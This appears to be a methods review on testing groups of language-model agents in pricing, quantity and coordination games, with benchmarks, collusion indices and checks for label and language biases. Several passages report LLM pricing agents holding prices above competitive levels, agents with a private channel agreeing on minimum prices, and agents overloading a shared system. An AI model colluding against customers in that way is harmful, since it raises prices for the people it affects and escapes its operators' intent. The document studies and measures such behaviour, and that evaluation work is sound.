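# Collective behaviour and hidden biases among language-model agents in games and markets

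## Basic ideas about language-model agents, games and collective behaviour

A large language model is a program that learns to continue a passage by training on very large amounts of text. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions. A language-model agent is such a model with a goal, a record of past events and the ability to act. The surrounding software calls the model again at each step. Some companies, including several airlines and a large Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods, now use generative AI to help set prices. When several agents trade in one market or draw on one resource, the result for each depends on what the others do. Researchers who study such groups therefore use ideas from network science and from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions.

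Researchers have looked mainly for group behaviour that no one instructed the agents to produce. Prices may rise even though no seller proposed raising them, a group of initially neutral agents may settle on a biased convention, and some agents may favour one another at the expense of the rest.

### How an agent plays

An agent works in a loop, unlike a chatbot that answers one question. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe this loop as repeatedly planning, acting and observing the outcome. Software around the model turns its text into actions and the results back into text. Reid and colleagues also warn that words such as "planning" and "colluding" describe patterns in what agents do and don't imply human-like intent.

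The pricing agents that Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, built for their experiments show the loop in detail. In each period the software sends every agent's model a prompt, which contains:

- the goal, which is to set prices that maximise the user's profit in the long run;
- the cost of one unit, and a ceiling meant to discourage absurd prices;
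- all sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, with the agent's own sales and profits;
- the plans and insights that the model wrote down one period earlier;
- a request for an explanation, new plans and insights, and a price.

A formula for customer demand then converts the prices into sales and profits. The new figures are added to the history and the next period begins, until 300 periods have run. The agents cannot send each other messages, and their prompts do not include the demand formula or the fact that the rival seller is a program.

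The notes matter because each call to the model is a separate computation with no memory of the last one. The model can use information from more than 100 periods ago only if it wrote that information down. The payoff, here profit, also reaches the model only as text. Older pricing algorithms adjust their internal estimates after every reward, but nothing inside the language model changes when profits rise. "Maximise profit" is an instruction, and testers have to check how well a given model follows it.

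Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, instead ask a model for a strategy in plain language, have the same model translate it into code, and let the code play every round. People can read the strategy before anyone deploys it, and a simulation can include hundreds of players. But the code may respond badly to situations its rules do not cover.

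### Payoffs, equilibrium and repetition

In mathematics, a game has players, actions each player can take, and a payoff for each player that depends on everyone's actions. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version below, two sellers, A and B, each choose a high or a low price. The first number in each cell is A's profit and the second is B's.

| | B prices high | B prices low |
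|---|---|---|
| A prices high | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A prices low | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A earns one unit more by pricing low, and the same holds for B. Both therefore price low and earn 1 each, although both would earn 2 if they priced high. The pair of low prices is a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one per player, where no player gains by changing only their own. An equilibrium is stable in this sense, but it need not be good for the players.

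When a game is repeated, a seller's strategy can depend on earlier rounds. Suppose each seller prices high until the other prices low, and from then on prices low forever. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. A seller who always cooperates earns 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ). A seller who undercuts in the first round earns 3 in that round and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Undercutting is no more profitable than cooperating when δ is at least one half. At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 20 and undercutting 12.

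*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) discusses a prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold. When the discount factor is below one half, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round, but at one half many other equilibria appear.

This is a special case of the folk theorem, which got its name because game theorists knew it long before anyone published it. A player's minimum payoff is the lowest payoff the other players can hold that player to, even if the player responds as well as possible. In the table it is 1, since a seller who prices low always gets at least 1. The theorem covers every combination of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than this minimum. If the players are patient enough, each such combination results from some Nash equilibrium of the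 infinitely repeated game. In the proof, the players follow a pattern that yields the desired payoffs, and if one of them departs from it, the others hold that player to the minimum from then on. A patient player has no reason to depart, because the lasting loss outweighs the one-time gain.

A threat to punish is not credible if carrying it out would hurt the punishers. Fudenberg and Maskin show that, under a stricter definition of equilibrium that rules out such threats, the theorem still holds with two players, and with more players if a fairly mild extra condition is met. The problem does not arise in the pricing table, because the punishment is a return to the one-round equilibrium, and no seller gains by being the only one to deviate from it.

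### What the folk theorem leaves open

The folk theorem shows which outcomes can last, but it allows so many that it can't be used to predict which one will occur. If the two sellers in the table are patient, high prices forever and low prices forever are both equilibrium outcomes. So is an arrangement in which both price high 60 per cent of the time and A undercuts B the remaining 40 per cent, which gives A an average of 2.4 and B only 1.2. B accepts this arrangement because it would otherwise average 1.

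Watching the game for longer doesn't help much either. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, showed that equilibrium places almost no restrictions on observable behaviour over a finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game, so a log of 300 periods of high prices is consistent with the theory, as is almost any other log.

In theory, if both players know which round is last, they defect in every round. No punishment can follow the last round, so they defect there, which leaves them nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Game Theory*, however, people who play with a known end tend to cooperate for a while and learn to defect earlier as they gain experience. Fudenberg and Maskin also prove that a long finite game can come close to any of the payoffs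 in the folk theorem if there is a small chance that a player is irrational in a particular way. This case may be more relevant to language models, since nobody can guarantee that a model will always choose its best reply. Still, a prompt that states the number of rounds sets up a different game from one that does not, so testers should record which they used.

The same gap appears in games without any conflict of interest. In a coordination game, players gain by choosing the same option, and which option they choose matters less. For example, everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right are both equilibria, and neither is better. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed that people in such games look for focal points, which are options that stand out to them and that they expect to stand out to others. Language models presumably learn focal points from their training text,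 but experiments are needed to find out which ones.

So something other than the payoffs must determine which outcome occurs. It may be the wording of the prompt, the model's training, or chance events in the first few rounds. Fish and colleagues, for example, got different price levels from two prompts that left the payoffs unchanged.

### Collusion, bias and coalitions

The competitive price is the price firms charge in the Nash equilibrium of a pricing game played once. The monopoly price is the price a single owner of all the firms would charge to maximise their total profit. In the small table, these are the low price and the high price, respectively.

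Collusion keeps prices above the competitive level. The OECD's *Algorithms and Collusion* (2017) distinguishes two forms. Explicit collusion rests on a written or oral agreement. In tacit collusion there is no agreement, and each firm keeps its price up because it recognises that its rivals will react to what it does. Economists look at the outcome, while competition law is concerned with how the firms reached it, as Harrington's *Tacit Collusion and Competition Policy* (2021) also notes. "Tacit collusion" is therefore best read as an economic term, not a legal finding, for prices held above the competitive level without communication or agreement. The OECD's *Algorithmic Competition* (2023) warned that existing law may not cover algorithms that arrive at such prices on their own, but reported no known cases at the time.

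Researchers disagree about what counts as collusion. Harrington's definition requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes undercutting unprofitable in the long run. Fish and colleagues use a broader definition, which requires only that learning algorithms produce prices above the competitive level without humans designing them to do so. Two agents that keep prices high only because they are bad at finding the profitable price cut would be colluding under the broad definition but not the narrow one, so high prices alone are enough to show collusion only in the broad sense.

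Experiments with and without a private channel illustrate both forms. In tests by the AI company Anthropic, reported in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), selling agents that could talk privately had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without any direct channel matched prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls both results collusion. The second may be collusion, but matching prices alone do not establish it, because identical agents with identical costs might well post identical prices while ignoring each other.

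A coalition is a subset of agents that act for joint advantage, possibly at the expense of the rest. Agents can also act alike without forming a coalition, because they run on the same model and see much the same prompt. Anthropic had 30 agents start building a computer game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. The agents' similarity can explain this even if the 18 were not working together against the other 12.

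Individual bias is an agent's preference between equivalent options before it has interacted with anyone. Collective bias is a group's tendency to settle on one of several equivalent options. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) used a naming game, in which randomly paired agents gain by choosing the same word. They found that interaction can amplify an individual bias, create a bias among neutral agents, or reverse the agents' initial bias. A single run can't show collective bias, because a group that reaches agreement has to settle on some word. Over many runs with two equivalent words, an unbiased group should settle on each about half the time.

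### Networks and emergence

Which agents can react to each other depends on which ones meet and what each one sees. These connections form a network, in which each node is an agent and each link joins two agents that deal with each other. A link can have a direction, if one agent sends and the other receives, and a weight, such as the number of trades. In some experiments the tester fixes the network in advance. In others the agents choose their partners, so the network is one of the results to measure.

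The information agents receive matters as much as their contact with each other. In the study by Fish and colleagues, sellers see every rival's price, so they can respond to a particular price cut. In the study by Willis and colleagues, players see only how many others cooperated in the previous round, so they can react to a fall in cooperation but cannot single out the player responsible.

A useful working definition of emergence is a group-level regularity that recurs over many runs and that tests of single agents do not predict. Whether a regularity counts as emergent therefore depends on the tests. Flint and colleagues recorded the probability that a model would choose each word for every memory an agent could hold. Simulations built from that record and the rules of interaction closely matched groups of live agents. The ordinary test, which asks an agent with an empty memory for its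 first choice, was not enough to reproduce the group's behaviour. Exhaustive tests are feasible with two words and a short memory, but not for an agent that reads 100 periods of prices and its own notes. A stricter definition, from information theory, requires that several agents together carry information about an outcome that none of them carries alone.

### Why passing single-agent tests does not certify a group

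An agent's behaviour depends on its input, and in a group much of that input comes from the other agents. A test of one agent covers the interaction histories that the tester thought of, but a few dozen rounds in a group can produce histories that the tester didn't anticipate. The agent's response to them then affects what the other agents see next.

Actions that are acceptable individually can also cause harm when many agents take them. Willis and colleagues describe many assistants that share an online service with limited capacity. One assistant can use the service heavily to help its user and do little damage, but if most of them do the same, the service slows down for everyone. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed job queues on a system with finite bandwidth and no other means of coordination. They flooded it with automatic requests, and one run ended with 2.4 million requests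 and 117 accepted jobs. Agents that share a model make this problem worse because they tend to make the same mistake at the same time.

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's 2026 review of real incidents for the Cooperative AI Foundation, concludes that safety properties often fail to carry over from individual agents to groups. A group may lack a property that all its members have, or have a dangerous one that none of them has. Anderson adds that single-agent evaluations might in theory bring out the same worrying behaviour in one agent, but cannot show how a larger group would develop.

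Single-agent tests are still useful because they catch faults that appear in an agent on its own, and testers need them to tell whether interaction added anything. Group tests also have limits, since each covers only the group size, mix of models and rules that the tester tried. In one case reported by Flint and colleagues, the group's preference reversed the individual preference only when there were at least six agents.

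### The order of work

The tester first chooses a game and calculates what equilibrium play and full cooperation would yield. These results serve as benchmarks for judging, for example, whether a price is high. Tests of a single agent then show whether it understands the task and what preferences it has before it interacts with other agents. Finally, the tester runs the group many times under the conditions of interest.

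If the group's behaviour differs from both the benchmark and the single-agent results, the next step is to check that the effect is real, because chance, a misunderstood prompt or mere similarity between agents can each look like coordination. If it is real, the experimenter can look for the cause by changing one thing and running the group again. This is easier with software agents than with human subjects because, as Fish and colleagues point out, an experimenter can reset a finished run to any earlier point, alter a single element such as an agent's notes, and let the run continue.

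## Choosing the game and calculating its benchmarks

A tester needs to calculate the benchmarks for the exact game the agents will face, because the same price can be close to the competitive level in one game and well above it in another. Suppose agents that sell competing products settle on a price of 1.50. In a standard test market with two sellers, the competitive price is 1.47, so these agents are competing about as hard as theory predicts. With four sellers in the same market, the competitive price is only 1.33, and 1.50 is almost a quarter of the way from there to the monopoly price.

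### Which game suits which question

| Game | Each agent chooses | Benchmark | What a departure can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing (Bertrand) | a price | competitive and monopoly prices | tacit collusion, price wars |
| Quantity (Cournot) | how much to produce | equilibrium and monopoly output | firms holding back output |
| Coordination | one of several equivalent options | equal frequencies over many runs | collective bias |
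| Social dilemma | how much to take or contribute | payoffs if all are selfish, and if all cooperate | overuse of a shared resource, or unexpected restraint |
| Network formation | partners | the links random choice would produce | favouritism, coalitions |

In a quantity game, total output determines one price for everyone. Take two firms with no costs and a price equal to 1 minus their total output. In the Cournot equilibrium, each produces 1/3, so the price is 1/3. A single owner of both would produce 1/2 in total, for a price of 1/2. Under perfect competition, where no firm is large enough to affect the price, the price would fall to the cost of production, here 0. As *Institutional AI* (2026) notes, the Cournot equilibrium typically lies between perfect competition and monopoly, so a price above cost is not evidence of collusion in this game.

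Pricing and quantity games also differ in how a self-interested firm responds when a rival holds back. In a pricing game, if a rival raises its price, the firm's best reply is usually to raise its own price a little too. In the quantity example, if a rival cuts its output from 1/3 to 1/4, the firm's best reply is to increase its own from 1/3 to 3/8. Joint restraint in a quantity game is therefore harder to explain as firms selfishly following each other's lead.

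The obvious benchmark is sometimes wrong. In a group of ten agents, five of each of two kinds, an agent that picks a partner at random will pick its own kind 44 per cent of the time, rather than 50, because only four of the other nine agents are of its kind.

Small details of the rules can also change a benchmark. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) uses a market where the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. If sellers can choose any price, competition drives the price down to cost. But many of the agents had to choose from 21 evenly spaced prices, which creates extra equilibria. If two sellers both price two steps above cost, each gets half the customers and earns two steps of profit on each one. Undercutting by one step would win all the customers but halve the profit on each, so neither seller gains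 by doing it. With two sellers, the equilibrium prices are cost, one step above cost and two steps above cost.

In more complicated games it can be easier to choose the equilibrium first and work backwards to the costs that produce it. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) let firms choose both their output and an investment that lowers their costs. They assumed an equilibrium with given market shares and a price of 1, then derived the unit costs that would make those shares optimal.

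### A pricing market with four sellers

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, used a four-seller version of the market in which Fish and colleagues had tested pairs of agents. Each firm sells one product that costs 1 per unit. Customers buy one of the four products or nothing. Firm i's share of the customers and its profit per round are

qᵢ = exp((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / [Σⱼ exp((2 − pⱼ)/0.25) + 1]

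πᵢ = (pᵢ − 1) qᵢ

where exp is the exponential function, pᵢ is the firm's price and the sum runs over all four firms. The 2 is the quality of each product, and the 1 in the denominator represents buying nothing. The 0.25 measures differentiation, or how attached customers are to particular products. The smaller it is, the more of them switch for a small saving. Economists call this logit demand.

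To find the competitive price, a program can start from any price and compute one firm's most profitable reply to three rivals who charge it. It then moves all four firms to that reply and repeats until the price stops changing. At that point p − 1 = 0.25/(1 − q). For a single owner of all four firms, the condition is p − 1 = 0.25/(1 − 4q). The two differ because a firm that raises its price alone loses customers to its rivals, while the owner of all four loses only the people who stop buying altogether. Lee's benchmarks are:

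| | Competitive | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.331 | 2.054 |
| Share of customers per firm | 0.246 | 0.191 |
| Share who buy nothing | 0.017 | 0.237 |
| Profit per firm | 0.0815 | 0.2011 |

These figures hold only for four sellers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this market with two to five sellers but compared every price with the two-seller benchmark of 1.47. They reported prices 11 per cent above the competitive level with four sellers and 3 per cent above it with five. Recalculating the competitive price for each number of sellers gives gaps of about 23 and 15 per cent. Prices did fall when the fourth and fifth sellers joined, but the five-seller market looks almost competitive mainly because the benchmark is too high for it.

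### The collusion index and the temptation to cheat

The collusion index expresses average profit as a position between the two benchmarks:

collusion index = (average profit − 0.0815) / (0.2011 − 0.0815)

If the firms earn 0.17 each on average, the index is 0.0885/0.1196, or about 0.74. They have captured roughly three quarters of what they could gain by moving from competition to monopoly.

It is also worth calculating whether rational sellers could keep prices that high, given that each is tempted to cheat. Suppose three firms charge 2.054. The fourth does best at about 1.61, where it attracts 59 per cent of all customers and earns about 0.355 instead of 0.2011. Suppose also that, after any such cut, everyone charges the competitive price forever. With a discount factor δ, colluding is worth 0.2011/(1 − δ) and cheating is worth 0.355 + 0.0815δ/(1 − δ). Colluding pays at least as well when

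δ ≥ (0.355 − 0.2011) / (0.355 − 0.0815) ≈ 0.56.

One can also read δ as the chance that the game continues for another round. A game with a 56 per cent chance of continuing lasts a little over two rounds on average, so sellers who expect to meet hundreds of times easily satisfy the condition.

A lower price is even easier to sustain. If all four firms charge 1.70, each earns 0.163, which gives an index of 0.68, and the threshold falls to about 0.33. Keppo and colleagues extend the calculation to sellers who may fail to notice a price cut, which makes high prices harder to sustain. If rivals notice a cut only half the time, the threshold for the monopoly price rises from 0.56 to about 0.72.

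The threshold depends on which price cut the tester assumes. In Keppo and colleagues' model, a seller can charge only the collusive price or the competitive one, so cheating means charging the competitive price. In Lee's market, that cut would earn only 0.268, and the threshold would be 0.36. Real agents can choose the more profitable cut to 1.61, so 0.36 makes collusion look easier to sustain than it is.

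Like the folk theorem, the threshold shows what can last but doesn't predict what agents will do, and language models may not discount future profit consistently. The calculation still helps in interpreting agents' prices. An agent that charges 1.61 while its rivals hold the monopoly price is well above the competitive price of 1.331, but a seller maximizing only its current profit would also charge 1.61.

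### When the profit index misleads

Profit rises with the common price up to 2.054 and then falls as customers stop buying, so two different prices can give the same profit. The average of 0.17 in the example could come from all four firms charging about 1.74 or from all four charging about 2.34.

Negative values are even more misleading, because they can come from prices that are too low or too high. The index is about −0.4 if all firms charge 1.14, which is below the competitive price, and also if they all charge 3.00, because hardly anyone buys. Taking a negative index to mean fierce competition would be badly wrong in the second case, where customers are worse off than under a monopoly. Some of Lee's markets did settle at 3.00.

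Lee therefore also reports a price index:

price index = (average price − 1.331) / (2.054 − 1.331)

It is about −0.26 at a price of 1.14 and 2.3 at a price of 3.00. Lee also sorts runs into categories, including one for average prices more than 0.3 above monopoly and one for average prices below 0.95, slightly under cost. Averages across runs can hide a mixture of these categories, so the number of runs in each is worth reporting too.

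Similar-looking indices from different studies may not be comparable. In their market with identical products, Bichler and colleagues set the index to 0 at cost and 1 at the highest price customers will pay, so two sellers on the price grid can have an index of 0.10 and still be in equilibrium. In their logit market, 0 is the competitive price.

A tester also needs a rule for deciding whether prices have settled. Lee counts a run as converged if no more than five of the last 50 rounds contain a price change above 0.005 by any firm. Keppo and colleagues require that, for 100 rounds in a row, no two sellers' prices differ by more than 5 per cent of the lowest price. That rule measures agreement between sellers more than stability, so two sellers whose prices fall together would pass, while two who hold steady at 1.60 and 1.80 would fail. Neither rule measures how high the price is, so agents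 that converge on the competitive price can also pass.

Keppo and colleagues end a run once it meets their criterion for stopping. In Lee's pilot, prices sometimes shifted late in a run, more often with some models than others. Lee therefore decided not to stop runs early, because doing so would have biased the comparison between models.

### Design choices to record

Bichler and colleagues argue that the thing to evaluate is the whole pricing system, including the way the software presents the market to the model. The same model can price competitively under one set-up and far above that level under another. A report of a test should therefore include at least:

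- The history each agent sees. Lee's agents saw the last 20 rounds, and those of Fish and colleagues saw 100. The format matters too. When Bichler and colleagues replaced the round-by-round record with a summary, the price index fell by roughly half.
- Memory between calls. When Fish and colleagues erased a lone agent's notes after every round, it found the monopoly price in 6 of 12 runs instead of all 12.
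- Whether agents see their rivals' prices. Hiding them also roughly halved the index for Bichler and colleagues, although with five runs per condition and large differences between runs the size of the effect is uncertain.
- The horizon, and what the prompt says about it. Lee ran 200 rounds but told the agents only that the number was unknown.
- The number of runs, and any rule for ending one early.
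- The sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each next word, along with the exact model version and reasoning setting. Lee used the providers' default of 1.0 because one of the four models accepted no other value.
- The prices agents can choose, and the currency scale. Fish and colleagues multiplied all prices by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs, since a model may not treat 2 dollars and 20 dollars alike.
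- What happens when the software can't read a reply. Lee's program kept the firm's previous price, which could make prices look stable if it happened often. It happened in 0.14 per cent of cases for the worst model.

### Checks to pass before the group test

If agents can't find a profitable price, a group of them may produce high prices by accident. The simplest way to test whether an agent can find one is to make it the only seller. Fish and colleagues did this with five models available in 2023, running each three times for 300 rounds. Only GPT-4 found the monopoly price, and it did so in all three runs. Claude Instant settled on a stable price every time, but it was never the monopoly price.

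The benchmark for this check is the best price for the number of products the agent sells, not the monopoly price of the group game. The owner of several products can charge more for each than the owner of one, because some customers who leave one product buy another from the same owner. With the parameters above, the best price is about 1.80 for one product, 1.92 for two and 2.05 for four. A tester who expected 2.05 from a lone seller with one product would wrongly reject a competent agent.

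Keppo and colleagues split the check into two parts. They first gave an open-weight DeepSeek model the demand formula, with unusual parameters so that it could not recall a familiar answer. Its prices were within 5 per cent of the correct one in 42 to 48 of 50 trials, depending on the task. They then hid the formula and let a lone seller learn from its sales. By round 224 its price had settled at 1.82, within 1 per cent of the optimum. The second test is closer to the group experiment, while the first helps show whether a failure comes from poor arithmetic or poor exploration.

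Another check is whether short-sighted agents compete. Sellers who care only about the current round have no reason to fear punishment, so they should charge the competitive price. Keppo and colleagues put a discount factor of 0 in the prompt, and pairs of DeepSeek agents averaged 1.472, almost exactly the competitive price. GPT-5-mini pairs failed the check, averaging 1.046, which is 29 per cent below the competitive price and barely above cost. GPT-5-mini may have applied the textbook result for identical products, though nobody tested that explanation. Part of the difference between patient and short-sighted GPT-5-mini agents therefore comes from the short-sighted ones pricing too low, and not only from the patient ones colluding.

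Deshpande and Jacobson tested the language models' competence by having them play against programmed opponents. Some opponents always played the equilibrium strategy, and others chose the best reply to recent market results. The models, GPT-4 in particular, did well against both, so incompetence is a less likely explanation for why they hold back output against each other. It remains possible, because an opponent that follows a fixed rule is easier to learn about than one that is also learning.

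The same idea works in the four-seller market. Three programmed sellers could charge 2.054 in every round, whatever the agent does. A competent agent should discover that it can safely cut its price and end near 1.61. If it stays at 2.05, it gives up about 0.15 per round even though the other sellers would not punish a cut, so its high prices in a group would be weak evidence that it is responding to a threat.

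### Why the run is the unit of analysis

One of Lee's conditions consists of 20 runs, each with 200 rounds and four sellers. This produces 16,000 prices, but the number of independent observations is much closer to 20, because each price depends on earlier ones and each seller reacts to the others. A market that happens to settle at a high price in round 30 may stay there until the end, in which case the remaining 170 rounds add little information.

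Lee measured this by dividing the last 150 rounds of each run into three blocks of 50 and calculating the collusion index for each block. The intraclass correlation, the share of all variation that lies between runs, was between 0.75 and 0.99 depending on the market. At a correlation of 0.9, three blocks from one run are equivalent under a standard formula to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.9), or about 1.07, independent observations, so 60 blocks from 20 runs are equivalent to about 21. Treating all 60 as independent would underestimate the standard error by about 40 per cent, and treating every round as independent would underestimate it by much more.

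The remedy is to reduce each run to one number, such as the average index over its last 50 rounds, and compare those numbers. To get a confidence interval, Lee repeatedly drew 20 runs at random from the 20 available, allowing repeats, and recorded how much the average varied. When Fish and colleagues compared prices under two prompts, they used only one firm from each run, since two firms in the same market are not independent either.

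Averages over runs can also be misleading. In some of Lee's markets, some runs ended near the competitive price and others near the monopoly price, so almost no run ended near the average. Plotting one point per run makes this split easy to see.

Runs take a lot of computing time, and most studies have few. Keppo and colleagues used ten per condition, each taking up to three days of computing, and Bichler and colleagues describe several mixed markets that were run only once. If an outcome never appears in ten runs, a 95 per cent confidence interval for its frequency still extends to about 28 per cent; with 20 runs it extends to about 16 per cent. Lee ran each condition 20 times, in two batches of ten, a day apart and with identical settings. In one market the average collusion index was 0.05 in the first batch and 0.65 in the second.

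## Testing how agents respond to labels, language and wording

In game theory, renaming an option should not change how agents play, because the name doesn't affect the payoff. But a language model receives the whole game as text and may respond to wording that is unrelated to payoffs. For example, if agents prefer the letter A and A means "cooperate", a group of them will look cooperative. Testers should measure such preferences before running agents as a group.

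Researchers hold the payoffs fixed, change one feature that should not matter, and compare the agents' choices. That feature can be the options' names or order, the language, the agent's assigned personality, the cover story or the units of the payoffs. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) uses the same four-player game throughout and separately varies the general wording, the strength of the assigned identities, the emphasis on payoffs and the labels. Changing several features together, as Fish and colleagues did with their pricing agents, can show that the prompt matters but not which part of it.

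### Option names and order

Names and order need separate tests because A usually comes first. Cooperation can carry the label A or B and can appear first or second, which makes four prompts. Suppose an agent cooperates at these rates:

| | Cooperation listed first | Cooperation listed second |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation called A | 80% | 70% |
| Cooperation called B | 50% | 40% |

The average across the four prompts is 60 per cent. Labelling the option A adds 30 percentage points, and listing it first adds 10. A tester who used only one of the prompts could have reported a figure as low as 40 per cent or as high as 80.

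Real models can have biases of this kind. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play*, had open-weight models play 1,000 repeated games with random payoffs. They used each model's internal activity to estimate what it expected its opponent to do, then worked out the best reply to that expectation. When the best reply was A, the model often gave it a probability above 0.9. When the best reply was B, the probability given to B was much lower and varied widely. After the researchers swapped the labels, the extra probability went to the option labelled A, not the option listed first.

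The order of options can also create false agreement. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 two-player scenarios. In the coordination games with visible payoffs, agents succeeded 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random choice. Shuffling the options lowered this rate by 10.5 percentage points on average, so some agents had probably matched by picking the first option listed.

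Random labels help testers distinguish a bias towards a letter from a tendency to cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, used them with 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. An agent that chose only by letter would cooperate about half the time under random labels, so a letter bias can't explain either figure. The rates also changed between versions, with the older GPT-4o Mini cooperating 50.3 per cent of the time. Testers therefore need to repeat these checks when a model changes.

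### Measuring a preference

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the prompt asks for only the letter A or B, the tester can read the probability of each directly. Suppose they are 0.54 and 0.36, with the rest on other tokens. The preference for A is then 0.54/(0.54 + 0.36), or 60 per cent. This method takes one call and has no sampling error, but the result covers only that one prompt. The method works poorly for models that reason before they answer, because the reasoning differs from call to call and the model has usually made its choice by the time it writes the letter. Some commercial services also don't provide the probabilities.

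The alternative is to ask the same question many times, in a new conversation each time, and count the answers. The counts depend on the sampling temperature. For a one-letter answer, a 60 per cent preference at temperature 1.0 becomes 79 per cent at 0.3, and at 0 the model gives the same answer essentially every time.

To tell a 60 per cent preference from 50 per cent, the number of independent draws needed is

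n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the preference if it exists (the test's power). Detecting a 70 per cent preference takes about 47 draws, and a 55 per cent preference about 780. Comparing two prompts takes more draws because both rates are uncertain. Telling 50 from 60 per cent, for example, takes about 390 draws per prompt. With ten draws, a test would detect a 60 per cent preference about one time in twenty.

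As with the pricing runs, ten rounds of one game do not count as ten independent draws.

### FAIRGAME

In *FAIRGAME*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) built software that automates such comparisons. A configuration file sets the payoffs, the model and the number of rounds, and a template in each language turns these into a prompt. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese. The prompt described each agent as cooperative or selfish. Every game lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated this in half the conditions. Agents could not communicate. The researchers ran each configuration ten times and collected 72,000 decisions.

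The tests used three versions of the prisoner's dilemma in which each agent should minimise its penalty. In all three, an agent that defects alone gets a penalty of 0, and one that cooperates alone gets a penalty of 10.

| Version | Both cooperate | Both defect | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Conventional | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| Harsh | 5 | 8 | 0.63 |

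The last column applies the calculation used for the pricing table to a game with no known end. In a single round, defection is the best reply in every version, so theory predicts no difference between them. In the experiments, all four models defected most in the harsh version and least in the mild one, the order that the theory of repeated games suggests.

In the conventional version, ten rounds of mutual defection gave each agent 60 penalty points, and ten rounds of cooperation gave each 20. Most results leaned towards defection, but they changed with language and personality even when the payoffs stayed the same. Penalties were generally lower in English, especially for GPT-4o and Claude, and stayed high in Chinese and Vietnamese, especially for Mistral. Agents also mostly cooperated more when they knew the number of rounds, although backward reasoning from a known last round predicts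 less cooperation.

The other game was the Battle of the Sexes, in which agents gain by matching but prefer different options. A match pays 10 to the agent who prefers that option and 7 to the other, and a mismatch pays nothing. Matching on either option is an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, both agents choose at random and match 48 per cent of the time. By the tenth round the Claude agents almost always matched, while the Llama agents remained largely uncoordinated.

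Buscemi and colleagues also score each model from 0 to 1 on its variability, its inconsistency between languages and its sensitivity to payoffs, and treat higher scores as worse. Sensitivity to payoffs should not count as a fault here, because the harsh version gives agents a better reason to defect.

A more serious weakness of the design is that option A always means "defect", so a bias towards A would look like selfishness. In the prisoner's dilemma of *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), A always means "cooperate", so the same bias would look like kindness. That paper acknowledges that its main experiment was not repeated with the labels or order swapped.

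Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, found that FAIRGAME's Arabic and Chinese templates tell agents to maximise a reward, although the payoffs are penalties. This mistake may explain the differences between these languages and English. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, compared only English and Vietnamese and still found that language sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model, so the mistake probably doesn't explain all of the language differences.

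Han and colleagues kept these templates but multiplied every penalty by the same positive number and compared cooperation within each language, so differences between languages couldn't confound the results. This scaling leaves all best replies unchanged, so cooperation should stay the same. Across ten scales and 200,000 decisions, cooperation changed with the scale for all five models. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27 to 91 per cent, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 37 to 45 per cent. The average over all models moved by only 15 percentage points, because some models' rates rose at scales where others' fell.

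Assigned personalities did not work as intended either. Qwen3 and Grok cooperated more at every scale when the prompt called them selfish. This may be because they read the penalties as rewards, which would make B, the choice the researchers count as cooperation, the selfish one. Asking each agent before the game which outcome is best for it would help check this.

### Does communication reduce language effects?

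In the follow-up, *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) let each agent send one message before every round. They compared GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick in English, Arabic and Vietnamese, using 47,520 decisions in the prisoner's dilemma and 15,840 in the Battle of the Sexes.

The effect of communication varied by model, language and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, communication lowered the Llama agents' penalties in Arabic and in most English conditions but raised them in Vietnamese, where they had been lowest, so penalties in the three languages moved closer together. GPT-4o's penalties rose slightly in all three languages, which does not fit the paper's general conclusion that communication fosters cooperation in this game. In the Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4o agents learned to match better without messages than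 with them, although this game had fewer runs and wide confidence intervals.

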